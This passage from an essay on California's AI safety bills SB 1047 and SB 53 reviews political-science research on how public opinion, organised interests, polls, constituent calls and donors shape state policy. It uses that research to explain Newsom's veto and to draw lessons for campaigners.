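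The working group's influence on SB 53 is well documented, but the idea that voters' opinions led Newsom to set up the group is a guess. He may have been more concerned about criticism from unions, actors, researchers or Wiener. In September 2023, eight months before the first poll on SB 1047, he had already ordered state agencies to study AI's risks to critical infrastructure.

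## Research on when majorities get their way

American states often reject policies that most of their residents support, so Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was not in itself unusual. Political scientists who compare state policy with public opinion find that majorities get their way between 50 and 60 percent of the time. Other researchers have run experiments on what politicians do when they learn what voters want. Most of this work covers legislators and familiar issues, with little on vetoes or subjects as new as frontier AI.

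### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a bill is worth $10 a year to each of California's 39 million residents and would cost each of five companies $20 million a year. The residents would gain $390 million a year in total, and the companies would lose $100 million. But few people will read a bill, let alone travel to Sacramento, for $10. Each company could spend millions of dollars fighting the bill and still come out ahead if the bill failed.

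Free riding makes the imbalance worse. If the bill passes, everyone benefits whether or not they helped, and one more letter hardly changes its chances, so even a resident who stood to gain $1,000 would have a reason to leave the work to others. Companies have the same incentive, but when there are only five, each can see whether the others are contributing and is big enough for its own effort to matter.

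The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed this reasoning into a guide to regulatory politics, notably in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He argued that the kind of fight a policy provokes depends on who bears its burdens and who benefits.

| | Benefits spread over many people | Benefits go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many people** | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Client politics, such as farm subsidies |
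| **Costs fall on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules | Interest-group politics, such as disputes between unions and employers |

SB 1047 belongs with the car safety rules. A handful of developers would have borne most of its costs, while any reduction in catastrophic risk would have protected everyone. Congress passed many such laws in the 1960s and 1970s, but Wilson thought they usually need a "policy entrepreneur", someone who takes up the cause of people who aren't organised, and that a scandal or disaster often helps. Senator Wiener filled that role for both bills, but he had no AI disaster to point to.

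The theory explains the outcome less well than it explains why few ordinary voters got involved. Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, and large unions and Hollywood actors joined them, so its supporters were not just scattered residents. The opponents included some academics and advocates of open-source AI, not only those protecting their profits. Newsom was choosing between two organised campaigns, and Olson's argument doesn't predict which would win.

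### Quiet politics and anger that hasn't happened yet

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters weren't paying attention. Politicians relied on the managers' expertise because the subject was technical and learning enough to disagree wouldn't win them votes. Once voters started to care, politicians had a reason to oppose the managers, and lobbying skill mattered less.

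Frontier AI in 2024 was technical and far down voters' list of priorities, so Culpepper's account suggests that the industry should have done well. Newspapers did cover SB 1047, and celebrities signed letters about it, but most of the attention came from people who already had a position. Culpepper's argument depends on attention from voters, because they can vote politicians out.

SB 53 fits Culpepper's theory less well, because its opponents campaigned mostly in private, which should have favoured them, yet the bill became law. One possible explanation is that the companies had already avoided the provisions they feared most, such as outside audits and limits on releasing models. If so, the theory is about what a law contains as much as whether it passes, and counting only signings and vetoes understates the industry's influence.

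Inattentive voters can still influence a politician who thinks they might start paying attention. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators try to anticipate the opinions these voters would form if something went wrong or a rival candidate brought up an old vote. Voters can punish a politician only if they notice a bad result, connect it with a government decision and connect that decision with the politician, a condition Arnold called traceability.

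A veto is easy to trace because one person signs it. If an AI system had helped cause a disaster in California soon after September 2024, any rival could have reminded voters that Newsom had rejected a bill designed to prevent it. That risk gave Newsom a reason to promise an alternative on the day of the veto, though he may have had others.

But traceability also gave Newsom a reason to veto the bill. The public would not have known if SB 1047 had prevented a disaster, but it would have heard, perhaps within months, if a famous company had left California and blamed the law. Newsom was also in his final term, so he could expect to leave office before many of the dangers the bill addressed became real. Arnold's theory is hard to test against a single decision, because researchers can't measure public anger that a politician has successfully avoided.

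### How often policy matches the majority

Researchers distinguish responsiveness from congruence. Policy is responsive if states with more public support for a policy are more likely to adopt it, and congruent if a state does what its own majority wants. Suppose support for a policy ranges from 55 to 75 percent across the states, and only states above 65 percent adopt it. Policy is then responsive, but it isn't congruent in the states at or below 65 percent, where a majority supports the policy and doesn't get it.

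In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National surveys contain too few people from small states, so they used statistical models to estimate opinion from people's characteristics and where they lived. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, but it matched the majority's view only half the time, about as often as would happen by chance.

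State policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues. A follow-up study of seven health and immigration policies, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found that states had since moved somewhat closer to public opinion, and that they were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was large. This suggests that SB 1047 had a better chance if voters really favoured it by 40 points than if its lead was the 15 points that remained after respondents heard who was on each side.

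Whether SB 1047 counts as a salient issue depends on the measure. It might count by newspaper coverage, which Lax and Phillips used, but would barely register among the problems Californians named as the state's biggest. In a thesis, Persano classed several policies as technical and low in salience, including the expansion of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and found that they matched majority opinion more often than prominent moral issues did. This is weak evidence, partly because Medicaid expansion was a major political fight in many states. Still, attention doesn't guarantee that the majority wins, since abortion and gun control attract organised minorities who care intensely.

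All these studies depend on polls, so the wording of the questions can affect which side counts as the majority. Matsusaka (2025) avoided that problem by using referendums. In some states, opponents of a new law can force a public vote on whether to keep it. The results show what voters in each district thought of the same text their legislator had voted on. In a draft of the study, Matsusaka (2024), which covers 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 laws in nine states, legislators had voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time.

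That figure is higher than Lax and Phillips's, but it measures individual legislators' votes, not the policies that resulted. The laws were also unusual, because opponents had collected thousands of signatures against each one. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka looked at ten high-profile issues across all 50 states and found that state policy matched the majority's view 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

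Whether California's law matches public opinion depends on which policies voters wanted. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires AI companies to publish safety plans and follow them, but California still doesn't require outside audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Most poll questions on SB 1047 were too short to show which of these policies people had in mind.

### Whose opinions count

The best-known research on unequal influence is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002, then checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. In 2014 Gilens and Page used these data to compare the influence of people with average incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and 43 major interest groups.

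Considered separately, average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each seemed to influence policy, as Bashir (2015) notes in a critique. When Gilens and Page included all three in one model, the effect of average citizens fell almost to zero. If the other groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. Its chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent rose from one fifth to four fifths, and from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups went from strongly against to strongly in favour.

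If those estimates were right, 60 percent support among Californians would hardly have improved SB 1047's chances once the industry opposed it. But other researchers have challenged the estimates on several grounds.

One objection to Gilens and Page is that the affluent and the middle class seldom disagree. *When do the Rich Win?*, a direct reply by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the two groups agree more than 90 percent of the time and that the rich win "only a little more often" when they don't, as quoted in Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the groups' support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class.

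Enns (2026) raises a newer objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had also looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this can create Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

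For example, suppose the policies that the affluent like more than the poor do average 40 percent support among the poor, and 40 percent of them pass. The policies that the poor like more average 60 percent support among the poor, but only 25 percent pass, perhaps because they cost more. Within each set, a policy may be more likely to pass the more poor people support it. But if a researcher combines the sets, the policies most popular among the poor will come mostly from the set that passes less often, and the poor will seem to have no influence.

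Enns, who works at Cornell University and the polling firm Verasight, found in Gilens's data that, within each set of policies, those with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. That does not prove that politicians listened to the poor. The opinions of middle- and high-income people were so similar (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match) that the data can't show whose views mattered. When Enns simulated politicians who listened only to the affluent, the poor still appeared to have influence.

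Enns therefore treated the public as a single group, compared it with interest groups, and found that both mattered. On a common scale, the estimated effect was 3.11 for the general public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is more relevant to SB 1047 than the one between income groups, because the main conflict was between a majority of voters and a set of companies. It suggests a popular bill with strong business opposition could either become law or fail.

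The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes the political conclusion. In an exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"* (2026), Gelman accepted the point about method but found it hard to believe that influence doesn't rise steeply among the very rich. Enns agreed that it probably does. The "affluent" in these studies had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022 dollars, roughly what two teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Several of the technology executives and investors who supported Newsom had given nearly that much to a single campaign, so neither side's estimates measure the influence of people like them.

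Research on California gives some reason to doubt that legislators ignore ordinary voters. Enns cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer residents were less well represented. But this may not apply to the AI bills, because a governor has different donors and ambitions from a member of the Assembly, and few ballot measures pit voters against a single powerful industry.

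Even very large majorities often fail to change policy. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals that 80 percent of the public supported became policy only about 43 percent of the time. A new law has to get past committees, two houses and an executive, and opponents can stop it at any stage. SB 1047 passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it.

### Do politicians know what voters want?

A politician can't follow public opinion without knowing what it is. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies.

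Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior aides often misjudged opinion in their districts or states on issues such as gun background checks and limits on carbon dioxide. Aides who had more contact with business groups tended to make larger errors. In an experiment, aides treated letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people. Only about a hundred aides took part, a small fraction of those invited, so the size of these errors is uncertain.

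Politicians may misjudge public opinion because of the people they meet. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* points out that policymakers tend to come from more affluent backgrounds and that their social circles shape their picture of the public. Politicians may also assume that voters share their views. According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Alex Furnas studied a broader range of political professionals and found support for the second explanation but less sign of a general conservative bias.

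Newsom probably saw at least some of the favourable polls on SB 1047, which supporters had been publicising for months, so ignorance of public support is not a convincing explanation for his veto. His staff could still have underestimated that support if the same biases affected them. Many of the people with easy access to the governor worked in or invested in technology, and Newsom spoke proudly of California's lead in AI. If he misjudged anything, it was more likely how much voters cared, which none of these studies measured.

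Politicians may also know what voters think and still discount it. In survey experiments published in 2016, Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes found that state and local politicians tended to assume constituents who disagreed with them were less well informed. On SB 1047 that assumption would often have been correct, and a governor who already disliked the bill could easily dismiss a poll of people who had just heard of it.

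### What happens when politicians see a poll

The best evidence that polls can change votes comes from New Mexico. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals before a 2008 special session of the legislature. They then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

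The effect was uneven, however. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment and estimated how receiving the results changed a legislator's chance of voting for the bill:

| Legislators | Change in chance of voting yes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −16 points | −34 to +2 |
| From districts with low support | −37.5 points | −67.5 to −5 |
| From districts with high support | +5 points | −22.5 to +35 |

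Bad news for the bill changed votes, while good news had no clear effect. The intervals are very wide because the experiment involved only about 70 legislators. Coppock had also concluded that legislators passed the information on to like-minded colleagues, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large. He withdrew that claim in a correction after finding a coding error (Coppock 2017), but the error did not affect the estimates in the table.

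SB 1047's supporters had less to gain from polls than its opponents did, because their polls showed support for the bill. This may help explain why the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, published its result just before the final votes. New Mexico's legislators were also unusually open to new information. They had no salary and few staff, and the researchers gave them local results they could not have got elsewhere. Newsom had a large staff, and the public polls gave him statewide figures that both sides had already disputed.

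*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter 2020) describes two later experiments that invited 2,346 legislators to view an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11 percent did so in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought, though so few looked that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The low interest also suggests that publishing a poll may not be enough to inform legislators.

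In both experiments the information came from academics. Neither tested a poll from an interest group, which politicians have good reason to trust less because its sponsor chose the questions and might not have published an unfavorable result. By late August 2024 politicians had also seen one poll with 70 percent support for SB 1047 and another with 28 percent. A politician without time to read how the questions were worded could reasonably have ignored both.

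### Calls and donations

Phone calls from constituents appear to influence legislators more than surveys do. In a Michigan experiment described in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

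Unlike polls, calls show that particular voters care about a bill. But few people would campaign against an anti-bullying bill, and the legislators heard from only one side, while Newsom also heard from organised opponents of SB 1047. The 4,000 calls that supporters counted in September 2024 would have averaged about 33 for each of California's 120 legislators, enough for a small office to notice. Instead, they went to one governor with 39 million constituents, after the Legislature had finished voting.

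Donors need far fewer people to get a hearing. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a random subset of the offices that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment measured access, not votes, but it makes the part of the SB 1047 story about donors easier to believe, because it shows that money can get people access to senior officials even when they ask for the same thing as everyone else.

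### What campaigners can take from this

A poll is most likely to help when politicians don't know what voters think, or wrongly believe that voters are against them. By September 2024, another statewide poll showing majority support for SB 1047 gave Newsom little new information. A more useful poll would have measured whether supporters had heard of the bill, how they ranked it against other issues, and whether they still supported it after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Campaigns have reason to avoid such questions, since the answers might embarrass them. Results for individual districts could also have helped in the Legislature, where each member represents different voters.

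Timing also matters, because politicians find it easier to follow their constituents before taking a public position. Supporters had not published any polls when the Senate first voted on SB 1047, and most of their calls to Governor Newsom came when he could no longer ask for amendments. On SB 53, Newsom's office helped shape the bill before it reached his desk. Campaigners could have changed its requirements by persuading his staff at that stage, even if few voters ever heard of the bill.

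Organising constituents is harder than polling them, but it is better evidence that people care. Olson's free-rider problem explains the difficulty, and why campaigns often work through groups formed for other purposes, such as unions and churches, whose members don't have to be recruited one by one. A governor planning a national campaign may worry more about losing a union's help than about mild disapproval from millions of people who will vote for him anyway.

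Raising salience is riskier because campaigners can't choose who pays attention or what they hear, though the research on congruence suggests that popular policies do better when people are paying attention. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the losing side in a conflict has a reason to bring in more people, in the hope of changing the balance. Opponents of a bill can do this as well as supporters, and opposition to SB 1047 in the Senate grew as the bill became better known.

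Attention can also shrink the majority, as happened with background checks on gun buyers once they were the subject of a ballot campaign. Politicians can change opinion themselves. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators send constituents letters explaining positions the constituents often opposed. Even letters that gave little justification moved people towards the legislator's view. A popular governor who defends a veto may therefore win over some of the voters who wanted the bill, especially on an issue where their opinions are new.

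Campaigners in California can use broad but weak support by putting a law on the ballot themselves. In 2024, an ordinary statute needed about 547,000 signatures to qualify. Supporters then only have to mark "yes" on a ballot they are already filling in, even if they don't care enough to call anyone or change their vote for governor. The threat of a ballot measure can also make politicians and companies more willing to compromise. But collecting the signatures costs millions of dollars, and the AI industry could afford to spend far more than that on persuading people to vote no.
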